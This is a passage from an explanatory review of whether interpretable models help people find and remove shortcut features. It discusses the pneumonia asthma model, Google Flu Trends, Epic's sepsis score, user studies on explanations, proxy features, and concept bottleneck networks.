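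Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model again gave patients with asthma a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had been treated earlier or more aggressively, and recommended investigating before changing those terms.

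This kind of model is simple to edit because each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average predicted risk roughly unchanged. But removing the asthma column from the data and refitting the model can change the curves of correlated features. Some of the asthma effect could then return through a feature such as wheezing, much as race effects may have moved to other features in the best-first model.

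Whether the asthma term is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana (2022) notes that the unedited model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually receive. A hospital deciding whether to give that care needs to know what would happen without it.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used a simple regression on how often people searched for certain terms to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually arrive about two weeks late, but search data are available immediately. Google chose 45 terms from about 50 million candidates by how well they matched 1,152 past CDC data points.

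Flu follows the seasons, and so do many unrelated searches, which can therefore correlate strongly with it. Chance alone would have produced weaker matches. If the data points had been independent, the best of 50 million random series would have had a correlation of only about 0.17 with them. The engineers found that searches about high-school basketball correlated strongly with flu, because both peak in winter, and removed them. Reading the list helped them find that proxy, but the model was still unreliable. Its first version completely missed the 2009 swine-flu pandemic, which arrived outside the usual season. This suggests that the remaining terms partly measured winter.

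Google revised the model in 2009, but the new version also had large errors. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and they were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season. In early 2013, they reached more than double the CDC's figure. Even using three-week-old CDC data as the estimate for the current week was more accurate. A model that combined past CDC data with the time of year had an average error about a third lower than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to that model cut the error to less than half of Google's, so the searches still contained useful information.

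The errors are well documented, but their causes are less certain. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by researchers who had analysed the errors in *Science*, describes two causes as probably at least partly responsible. One is that Google's engineers left earlier CDC reports and seasonal estimates out of the model. One week's error helped to predict the next, so a model that used recent CDC data could have corrected much of the error.

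The other likely cause is that Google changed its search engine. In 2011, it began to suggest additional search terms, and in early 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could increase flu searches without more people being ill, which is a conditional shift. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell closely with the model's errors, which supports this explanation but does not prove it. Alarming news coverage, which some people blamed instead, is unlikely to have kept the estimates too high for two years.

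Outside researchers could not test these explanations directly, because Google never published the 45 terms. This made the model a black box in practice, despite its simple form. With the list, researchers could have checked which terms rose after each change to the search engine and recalculated the estimates without them.

### The Epic sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis score was also a simple formula that its owner kept secret. Its accuracy varied widely between external evaluations, with AUCs cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the score did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The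 researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. That would make prediction difficult whether or not the model relied on a proxy.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested more directly whether the score reflected what doctors were already doing. For 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, they noted when doctors first ordered antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. They then calculated the score's accuracy three times, each time including fewer of its predictions.

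| Predictions included | AUC | Share of alerts that were right | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

About 5% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis, so an alert in the last row was about as informative as picking a patient at random. Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain signs that someone has already recognized the outcome. Doctors learn little from a prediction based on such signs because they already suspect the outcome.

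Part of the decline may have other causes. Earlier predictions are based on less data, whatever the model's inputs. The evaluation also used each hospitalization's highest score before the cut-off. Doctors usually ordered treatment for sepsis patients early, often within hours of admission, whereas many other patients may have had days to reach a high score by chance. This would lower the AUC and could push it below 0.5 even if the score were somewhat informative.

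Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, was also tentative about the cause, saying in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's inputs may encode "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" of sepsis. Epic replied that other organizations had reported better patient outcomes with the same model under different working arrangements. The first version is documented to have used antibiotics as a predictor, and its accuracy is documented to have fallen sharply when Kamran and colleagues excluded later predictions. How much of its poor performance came from that predictor can only be inferred.

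The second version, built from boosted trees, did not fail in this way. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each of the four health systems when they counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Dutta and colleagues, using the most common research definition of sepsis, found no decline when they counted only predictions made before orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. Before the first lactate order, however, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that this cut-off also changed the mix of patients compared.

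The second version still uses the drugs and procedures that patients receive as inputs, so its better results do not show that Epic removed every sign of the doctors' judgement. The local training and Epic's other changes to the model could also have helped. The role of antibiotics would be much easier to settle if the first version's weights were published. A hospital could then set the weight on antibiotics to zero, recalculate the scores for past patients and compare how accurate the original and recalculated scores were before treatment began.

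## Can people find a shortcut by reading the model, and does removing it help?

Rudin's claim that an interpretable X-ray model would have exposed its reliance on the word "portable" depends on five steps. The shortcut must be visible in the model, and someone must notice it, correctly judge that it will fail elsewhere, and remove it. The edited model must then be more accurate on the shifted data than the unedited one. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. Most experiments have tested just one or two of these steps.

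### Explanations that name the wrong feature

In a readable model, a shortcut is easy to see if it has its own term, such as a weight on antibiotic orders. With a black box, the reader has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, a simpler account fitted to the finished model. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of a case, for example by removing words from a text, and fits a small linear model to the black box's predictions for those copies. Another method, SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs.

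An explanation can match a black box's predictions on every training case and still identify the wrong feature. Suppose doctors at one hospital order antibiotics for every patient with high lactate and nobody else, and a black box flags every patient with an antibiotic order. The explanation "it flags patients with high lactate" would be right about every patient there, and a doctor who read it would probably approve the model. At a second hospital, where half the patients have high lactate and half have antibiotic orders but the two are unrelated, the explanation would be right only half the time. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) uses an abstract version of this example.

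They also measured the problem on real data. They trained neural networks on records from one population, fitted explanations to the networks, and counted how often each explanation gave the same answer as its network. They repeated the count on a second population. In the table, MUSE summarizes a black box as a set of rules. ROPE, the researchers' own method, fits the explanation so that it still agrees with the black box under the worst of many small changes to the inputs.

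| Explanation | New crimes on bail, two states | Graduation on time, two school districts | Diabetes, two counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, most faithful version | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

Even before the shift, every explanation disagreed with its network on at least 16% of cases. LIME and SHAP explain single cases, and the researchers combined a few of these explanations to summarize a whole network. An explanation of one prediction may therefore be more faithful than the summary.

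The second hospital could fit a new explanation to its own patients using the black box's predictions, without knowing their outcomes. That might reveal the reliance on antibiotics, but only if someone checked again after the move. A readable model can't fail in this way, because people read the same formula that makes the predictions.

### Noticing a mistake in a single prediction

Showing people a model's formula does not necessarily help them catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Some participants had a model that used all eight, and others had one that used only two:

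$$\text{price}=\$350{,}000\times\text{bathrooms}+\$1{,}000\times\text{square feet}-\$260{,}000$$

Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, with one exception, so almost the only difference between the groups was how the model was presented.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, which suggests that they understood it. To test whether they would notice a mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms there are.

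Participants who saw the weights corrected this prediction less than those who did not. In the first experiment, the difference was about $37,000, or 0.19 standard deviations, based on the published analysis. In the second, which divided all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people, it was about $6,700, or 0.34 standard deviations. Both effects are small, but they are the opposite of what advocates of readable models would expect.

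The exception was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1.19 million. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, although the models helped on ordinary apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, those who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who didn't. In the last experiment, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The weights again reduced corrections among participants who saw no warning, this time by about 0.36 standard deviations, but made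 no significant difference among those who saw it.

The results concern laypeople checking one prediction at a time, so reading a model may still help an expert who reviews it before anyone uses it. The researchers designed the strange apartments by reading their own model. They saw the large weight on bathrooms and realized the model would give absurd prices for small apartments with many bathrooms. They note that this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box.

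### Planted faults in income data

Data scientists are more likely than laypeople to review a model in this way. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 of them at a large technology company. Each worked with a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had an additive model with a plot of each curve, and five had boosted trees with SHAP plots. The two models were almost equally accurate.

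The researchers had planted several faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as if someone had filled in missing values. This created a shortcut, because predicted income jumped at exactly 38. They then asked questions that pointed to each problem, such as how age related to income. Any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer counted as noticing the problem.

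| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty wrong predictions are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Two features that both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Three names for the same type of employer | 1 of 11 |

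Almost all participants recognized that old data might be a problem, but they could have known that without reading the model. The filled-in ages are a closer test of whether people notice a shortcut, and most participants missed them despite the hint. With so few participants, the true share of people who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 69%.

One participant noticed the shortcut but wrongly accepted it as reasonable. The participant saw that age 38 had the strongest positive effect and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

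Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning, using the same data and models. Those who saw the additive model answered questions about the plots more accurately, and with less mental effort, than those who saw SHAP plots. For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two thirds of all participants leaned towards using the model. The survey is good evidence that additive models are easier to read, but it also shows that people may recommend a model even when they have doubts about it.

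### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

People find a shortcut more easily when someone has told them what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with neural networks that classified images. They added a shortcut, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to images from other classes made it choose the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time.

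In their experiment, 200 people looked at networks that identified dog breeds. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Uninformed: sound network | Uninformed: faulty network | Informed: sound network | Informed: faulty network |
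|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map of important pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants who saw concept scores gave the faulty network a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who did not know about the shortcut. That may be slightly too harsh, because among those people, the median rating was one point lower for the faulty network than for the sound one when they saw heat maps or concept scores, and the same for both when they saw only predictions. But a rating of 3 is neutral and would probably not keep a faulty network out of use.

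Concept scores are of limited use for finding unknown shortcuts, because someone has to name a concept before the method can score it. Heat maps don't need a named concept, but the viewer has to look at an image that contains the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues analysed the maps directly and found that maps of faulty networks usually highlighted a visible tag but failed to show reliance on a blurred background. Maps of sound networks often highlighted the tag too, which could lead people to reject a good model.

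*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some post-hoc explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its proposed measure compares explanations of networks that rely on a shortcut with explanations of networks that do not. The measure can show that an explanation contains the information needed to detect a shortcut, but people may still overlook it, as most of Kaur and colleagues' participants overlooked the filled-in ages.

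Unknown shortcuts should be easier to find in a readable model of tabular data than in a model of images, because the tabular model's inputs have names and a reader can go through all of them. Adebayo and colleagues did not test such models. The experiments on noticing date from 2018 to 2022, and none tested readers who had help from a language model.

### Judging and deleting words

Shortcuts are easier to recognize in text, because any reader can tell that some words are unrelated to the subject. A common test uses old messages from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest of 500 trees that classified 92.4% of test messages correctly. According to LIME, removing the word "Posting" from one message would lower the predicted probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43. "Posting" is part of the message's technical header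 and has nothing to do with religion.

A reader may still miss such a fault if the examples they see don't reveal it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that distinguished messages about electronics from messages about cryptography with 92.1% accuracy. For one message, the most important words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". According to the paper, these words are relevant and make the model seem very credible. For another message, the most important words were uninformative.

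Even the credible explanation is suspect. "Sternlight" looks like a surname, and Netcom was an internet provider, so both words may have identified a frequent author instead of the topic. If so, they would fail on text by other people. Here, too, the explanation showed a likely shortcut, but the reader mistook it for a sensible feature.

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether removing the shortcuts people found improved accuracy on new text. They used the messages about religion because they knew that the headers and authors' names would inflate accuracy on ordinary tests. For a more realistic test, they collected 819 webpages about atheism and 819 about Christianity. A classifier that relied on headers would do badly on these pages.

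In one of their experiments, people without expertise in machine learning read explanations of the classifier's predictions and marked words for deletion. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words, and it was more accurate on the webpages than the unedited version. This is the clearest evidence that finding and removing shortcuts can help when the data change.

However, the conditions favoured success, because the researchers chose data with many known shortcuts that participants could recognize with ordinary knowledge. It is much harder to judge whether an antibiotic order is a shortcut, since such orders do have a real connection with sepsis. Participants also read explanations of a classifier rather than its whole calculation, so the experiment is stronger evidence for editing models than for using readable ones.

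### Doctors edit a readmission model

Medical features are harder for a reader to judge. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) asked doctors at the University Hospital in Münster, Germany, to edit an additive model that predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The data covered 15,589 stays between 2006 and 2019, of which 5.7% were followed by one of these outcomes.

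An algorithm reduced 1,423 candidate features to 80 curves, then added five surfaces for pairs of features. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected all 85 terms in four hours, or about three minutes each. At that rate, checking 1,423 curves would have taken about 70 hours, so reducing the number of features made the inspection practical.

The team found problems with 33 terms and removed 18 of them. It removed ten because nobody could tell what they meant, six because they reflected how staff had recorded the data, and six because they contradicted medical knowledge. Some terms had more than one of these problems.

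Five of the removed curves concerned a blood-clotting test. The model predicted a lower risk for patients whose highest result over three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team traced this pattern to an old way of carrying out the test on heart-surgery patients. The hospital had changed the procedure in 2019, so the pattern would not hold for future patients. Histograms of the test results helped the team recognize the change, and nobody had raised the problem before.

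Whether the removals improved accuracy is much less clear. Hegselmann and colleagues tested several versions of the model on the same held-out patients from the most recent part of the data:

| Version of the additive model | Terms | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidate curves | 1,423 | 0.652 | 0.151 |
| Selected curves | 80 | 0.681 | 0.130 |
| Selected curves and five pair terms, which the team inspected | 85 | 0.646 | 0.113 |
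| After the team's edits | 67 | 0.680 | 0.119 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that inspecting the model improved performance on the held-out data, which suggests better generalization. The edited model was better than the 85-term version on both measures. But the version with 80 curves and no pair terms matched the edited model's AUC to within 0.001 and had a larger area under the precision-recall curve. The improvement therefore seems to come from dropping the five pair terms. Removing the other 13 terms, including the five clotting curves, brought no visible benefit. All the differences are also small compared with the variation between the researchers' repeated runs, which had standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.034 for the AUC.

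The team removed the pair terms because it could not interpret them, and did not know whether they were wrong. If the improvement is real, the team's preference for readable terms led it to remove interactions that did not hold up in later data. But anyone could have found the same improvement by comparing the 80-term and 85-term versions on later patients, without reading either.

The team deleted 13 single-feature curves together and saw no overall benefit. Removing the clotting curves may still have helped, because losing useful curves could have cancelled the gain. A test that removed only the clotting curves, on patients treated after the procedure changed, would have shown their effect more directly.

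The external test doesn't show whether editing helps a model perform well at a new hospital. Hegselmann and colleagues used records of 19,108 stays at a medical centre in Boston, but they retrained the models on those records instead of testing the versions trained in Münster. They also didn't test an unedited additive model in Boston. The retrained additive model had an AUC of 0.760 and the retrained boosted trees had 0.772, which shows that the chosen features were useful in another hospital's data.

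The doctors' comments also raise doubts about the judgement step. They said they tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they trusted the algorithm more when a curve was hard to interpret. They kept an age curve with an unexplained peak at 60. Most terms had at least a slight problem, so the team removed only those that would affect many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would often have made different choices.

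### Features that take over after a deletion

Deleting a shortcut can fail even if everyone has judged it correctly, because another feature may carry the same information. Recall the earlier example with a laboratory measurement $T$ and a treatment proxy $P$, which both reflect the severity of an infection at the first hospital. Now add a second proxy, $Q$, which records orders for blood cultures and closely follows $P$:

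$$Q=P+e_Q,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(e_Q)=0.25$$

At the second hospital, $P$ is again unrelated to severity. $Q$ still follows $P$, so it is unrelated to severity too. The table gives the model's mean squared error after different edits.

| Model | Prediction | Error at the first hospital | Error at the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $0.17T+0.67P$ | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| $P$ deleted, no refitting | $0.17T$ | 0.72 | 0.72 |
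| $P$ deleted, then refitted | $0.25T+0.50Q$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| $P$ and $Q$ deleted, then refitted | $0.50T$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The original model gives $Q$ no weight because $Q$ adds no information beyond $P$, so someone who reads the model has no reason to suspect $Q$. After $P$ is deleted, refitting gives $Q$ a large weight, and the error at the second hospital is as high as if the model predicted the average for everyone. Wheezing could replace asthma in the pneumonia model in the same way.

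Tests at the first hospital would not reveal this failure. Of the three edited models, the refitted one that uses $Q$ has the lowest error there but the highest at the second hospital. Deleting $P$ without refitting keeps $Q$ from taking over the role of $P$, but for the best edit, the reader must find both proxies and then refit.

Finding every stand-in is difficult. Only three of the 11 data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study noticed that two features contained exactly the same information about education. Deleting one of two such features and refitting the model would change almost nothing. Stand-ins can also appear when nobody deletes a feature. The algorithm at Münster left out some known risk factors, and Hegselmann and colleagues suggest that other features may have carried their information. For instance, blood loss usually indicates recent surgery.

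Another risk is that the deleted proxy would have kept working. Compare the original model in the table with the one that uses only the measurement. If the proxies work at the second hospital as they did at the first, the original has an error of 0.17. If they fail completely, its error is 1.28. The measurement alone has an error of 0.50 either way. On average, deletion pays only if the chance of complete failure is above

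$$\frac{0.50-0.17}{1.28-0.17}\approx 0.30$$

A doctor who recognizes that antibiotic orders depend on local habits still has to estimate how likely those habits are to differ at other hospitals. Reading the model shows how much weight it gives the orders, but estimating that likelihood requires knowledge of the other hospitals.

### Refitting on balanced data

One remedy doesn't require reading the model. The last layer of a neural network classifier usually works like a logistic regression on features that the earlier layers compute. In 2023, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues proposed keeping those features and refitting only the last layer's weights, using a set of cases in which the shortcut no longer predicts the outcome. For the waterbird images described earlier, such a set would contain equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water. Refitting tends to shift weight from features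 of the background to features of the bird.

The same method works on the example above. Refitting all the weights on cases where $P$ is unrelated to severity would give $P$ and $Q$ weights of zero and $T$ a weight of 0.50. The error would be 0.50 at both hospitals, the same as after finding and deleting both proxies by hand. Nobody would have to discover $Q$, because balancing the cases on $P$ also breaks the link between $Q$ and severity.

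The remedy requires someone to know what the shortcut is and to record it, along with the outcome, for each case in the balanced set. Adebayo and colleagues' informed participants were in a similar position, since they already knew which shortcuts to look for. If the balanced set breaks the outcome's link with antibiotic orders but not its link with an unrelated shortcut, such as a billing code, the refitted model may keep using the code.

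A hospital with enough outcome data can refit the model on its own patients without first identifying the shortcut. Refitting would also let the model keep using a proxy to the extent that it still predicts outcomes there. But refitting can't help if the earlier layers never learned the reliable feature. For example, it could help the networks in the simplicity bias experiments only if they had learned some of the complex features without using them.

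A logistic regression has no earlier layers, so refitting its last layer means refitting the whole model. Readable models can therefore benefit from balanced data as black boxes can, and reading the model can help people choose the data. At Münster, the inspection revealed that the clotting test had changed in 2019. Instead of deleting the five curves, the hospital could have refitted them on patients tested under the new procedure, once it had enough of their outcomes.

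## Do interpretable parts inside neural networks give the same protection?

Images, text and sound don't come in named columns that a person can check, and neural networks predict from them far better than any model a person could read in full. Researchers who want some of the benefits of a readable model therefore build a readable layer into a network or extract one from its internal calculations. The rest of the network remains a black box, so it can still learn a shortcut in the layers before the readable part.

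### Named concepts between the image and the label

A concept bottleneck model predicts in two steps. A neural network $g$ first estimates a list of concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wings. A second model $f$ then predicts the label from those estimates alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

If $f$ is a logistic regression, a person can read the second step, but the first step is as hard to follow as any other neural network.

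In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this design on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. They trained the two steps in three ways. The independent version trains $f$ on the true concepts, the sequential version trains it on the concepts estimated by the already trained network, and the joint version trains both steps together.

To create a shift, the researchers cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background. One cuckoo species, for example, always appeared on forest paths. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so that cuckoo species appeared in coffee shops.

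| Model | Species error, ordinary photographs | Species error, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The first column comes from models trained and tested on ordinary photographs, so the difference between the columns does not measure the drop caused by the new backgrounds. Accuracy can be compared fairly within the second column. With changed backgrounds, the bottlenecks identified about 14 more birds in every hundred than the standard network, but they still got nearly half the birds wrong.

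Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to many species sharing a concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds. The background still predicted every concept in training, because all birds of a species had the same concept labels, but using it required a more complicated rule. If 40 species have black wings, a network could detect black wings by learning 40 types of place or by learning what black wings look like. Networks tend to learn the simpler rule, which here was to recognize the wings themselves, and that rule stays reliable when the backgrounds change.

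The bottlenecks also had an advantage unrelated to readability, since they learned from 112 concept labels that the standard network never received. In a linear version of the problem, Koh and colleagues proved how much such labels can help. Let $k$ be the number of concepts, $d$ the number of inputs, and $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ the noise in the concepts and the outcome. With very large samples, the avoidable error of the independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

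$$1-\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\,\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_Y^2}$$

With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and nine times as much noise in the outcome as in the concepts, the ratio is about 0.11. That gain applies to new cases from the same source as the training data, with no shift. On ordinary photographs, a network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task, but did not have to base its final prediction on them, had the lowest error, 16.2%. The comparison on changed backgrounds did not include this network. If it had done as well as the bottleneck models there, the extra labels would explain their advantage.

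Koh and colleagues warn against expecting an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. A concept such as "near water" would encode the background in the readable layer.

### Concept estimates that depend on something else

The number labelled "bone spurs" in a concept bottleneck model can carry information about more than bone spurs, so a large weight on it can mislead a reader. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, checked this on knee X-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. They trained bottlenecks with only one concept each. The true value of a single concept predicts the grade with a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottlenecks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Their single number must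 therefore have carried much more information about the grade than the named concept does.

Such leakage could include a shortcut. If the word "portable" on an X-ray predicts severe disease, joint training can add that information to the estimate for bone spurs, and inspecting the second step would not reveal it. Independent training does not reward the network for doing this, and its one-concept errors were close to those of the true concepts. On the birds with changed backgrounds, however, the joint and independent versions did equally well, so leakage did no visible harm there.

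Leakage can also undermine a kind of correction that only a bottleneck allows. If the model reports a bone spur where there is none, a doctor can correct that concept, and the prediction changes accordingly. In a simulation by Koh and colleagues, replacing just two concepts with their recorded values cut the typical error on knee X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such corrections could help at a new hospital where the network misreads some concepts, although the simulation involved no shift. But in a joint model that gave the concepts too little importance during training, the same corrections slightly increased the error.

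Even an accurate concept estimate may come from the wrong part of an image. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps of the pixels that influenced each estimate. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also found that the highlighted regions did not match what a person would consider relevant. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that heat maps are weak evidence, because existing methods for making them may be poorly suited to these models.

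The labels may be part of the cause. When every bird of a species has the same concept labels, a network can identify the species and output the concepts that go with it. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), models trained on chest X-rays with one set of concept labels per diagnosis used much the same regions for every concept. Models trained on other data in the same paper did better, using distinct regions for different concepts.

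### Birds with one altered attribute

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a bird and keep the rest the same. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) did this with an image generator, making 38,400 pictures of 33 species. One example is a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. A model that infers a bird's attributes from its species will wrongly label the crown blue.

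The researchers recorded how often each model reported the new attribute and how often it did not report the old one. The middle column below is 100% minus the second figure, which is how often the model still reported the old attribute.

| Model | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the removed attribute | Concept accuracy, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
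| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Separate network for each concept | 0.4% | 0% | 79.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The two ordinary bottlenecks reported the attribute that was gone more often than the one that was there. Their high accuracy on ordinary photographs is also suspicious, because people looking at those photographs agreed with the attribute labels only 82.5% of the time. The labels describe the species, and a given photograph may not show every attribute. A model that agrees with them 96.7% of the time has probably learned each species' labels rather than what the photograph shows.

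Bader and colleagues emphasize that no model detected the new attribute even half the time, the rate expected from coin flips. But detection rates alone can mislead, because most concepts are absent from most birds and a model may be biased towards predicting "absent". The separate networks appear to have had this bias and still scored 79.4% on ordinary photographs. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, predicted the new attribute far more often than the removed one. Its estimates evidently depend on the image to some extent, so it is too strong to conclude that every tested model lacks grounding.

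The style of the generated pictures could also have confused the models, but this is unlikely to explain everything, since Bader and colleagues kept only species that a separate bird classifier recognized perfectly in generated pictures. Training on far more data helped somewhat. Networks trained to match images with text chose the right attribute from a list up to 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for chance and 92.4% for people.

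*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) tested a standard classifier and a concept-based one on smaller disturbances. Both were built on the same type of pretrained network, so a better underlying network could not explain a difference. The concept layer did not consistently make the model more robust, but it changed which disturbances affected the model and where their effects appeared.

The result was more favourable for models that process sound. In 2025, researchers compared models that recognize the emotion in a piece of music, using adversarial examples, which are recordings altered slightly and deliberately to make a model fail. A model designed around meaningful features withstood them better than a black box did. It was about as robust as a model trained specifically to resist such attacks, and it required less computing. The comparison shows that an interpretable design can reduce sensitivity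 to small, hostile changes. It did not test natural shifts, such as a new genre or a different microphone, which are not chosen to do the most damage.

### Deleting a concept

When a shortcut has its own concept, a person can delete it. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, made this possible for networks that someone has already trained. Such a network turns each image into a long list of numbers, $h(x)$. For each concept, the method takes example images with and without it and finds the direction $c_i$ in these numbers that best separates them. An image's score for the concept is its position along that direction:

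$$s_i(x)=\frac{\langle h(x),c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

A sparse linear model then predicts the label from the scores. A person can edit the model by setting the weight on an unwanted concept to zero.

In a user study, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that such edits significantly improved accuracy after a shift, without retraining or data from the new setting. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues a model's training on labelled examples from the new setting. Edits are therefore most useful before a model is moved to a new site, when the hospital has no outcomes from there yet.

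Adding the readable layer lowered performance even before any edit. On small photographs of ten kinds of object, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 77.7%, and with a hundred kinds it fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. For skin cancer, a version with eight concepts nearly matched the original network on one collection of images, with an AUC of 0.947 against 0.963. The gap was wider when the researchers reused the network on a second collection, at 0.736 against 0.821. They describe the version with the readable layer as matching the original on both collections, which is hard to reconcile with the second result.

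A hybrid version recovers most of the lost accuracy by adding a correction computed directly from $h(x)$. But this correction bypasses the concepts. If a background helps predict the label in training, the correction can still use it after someone deletes the background concept.

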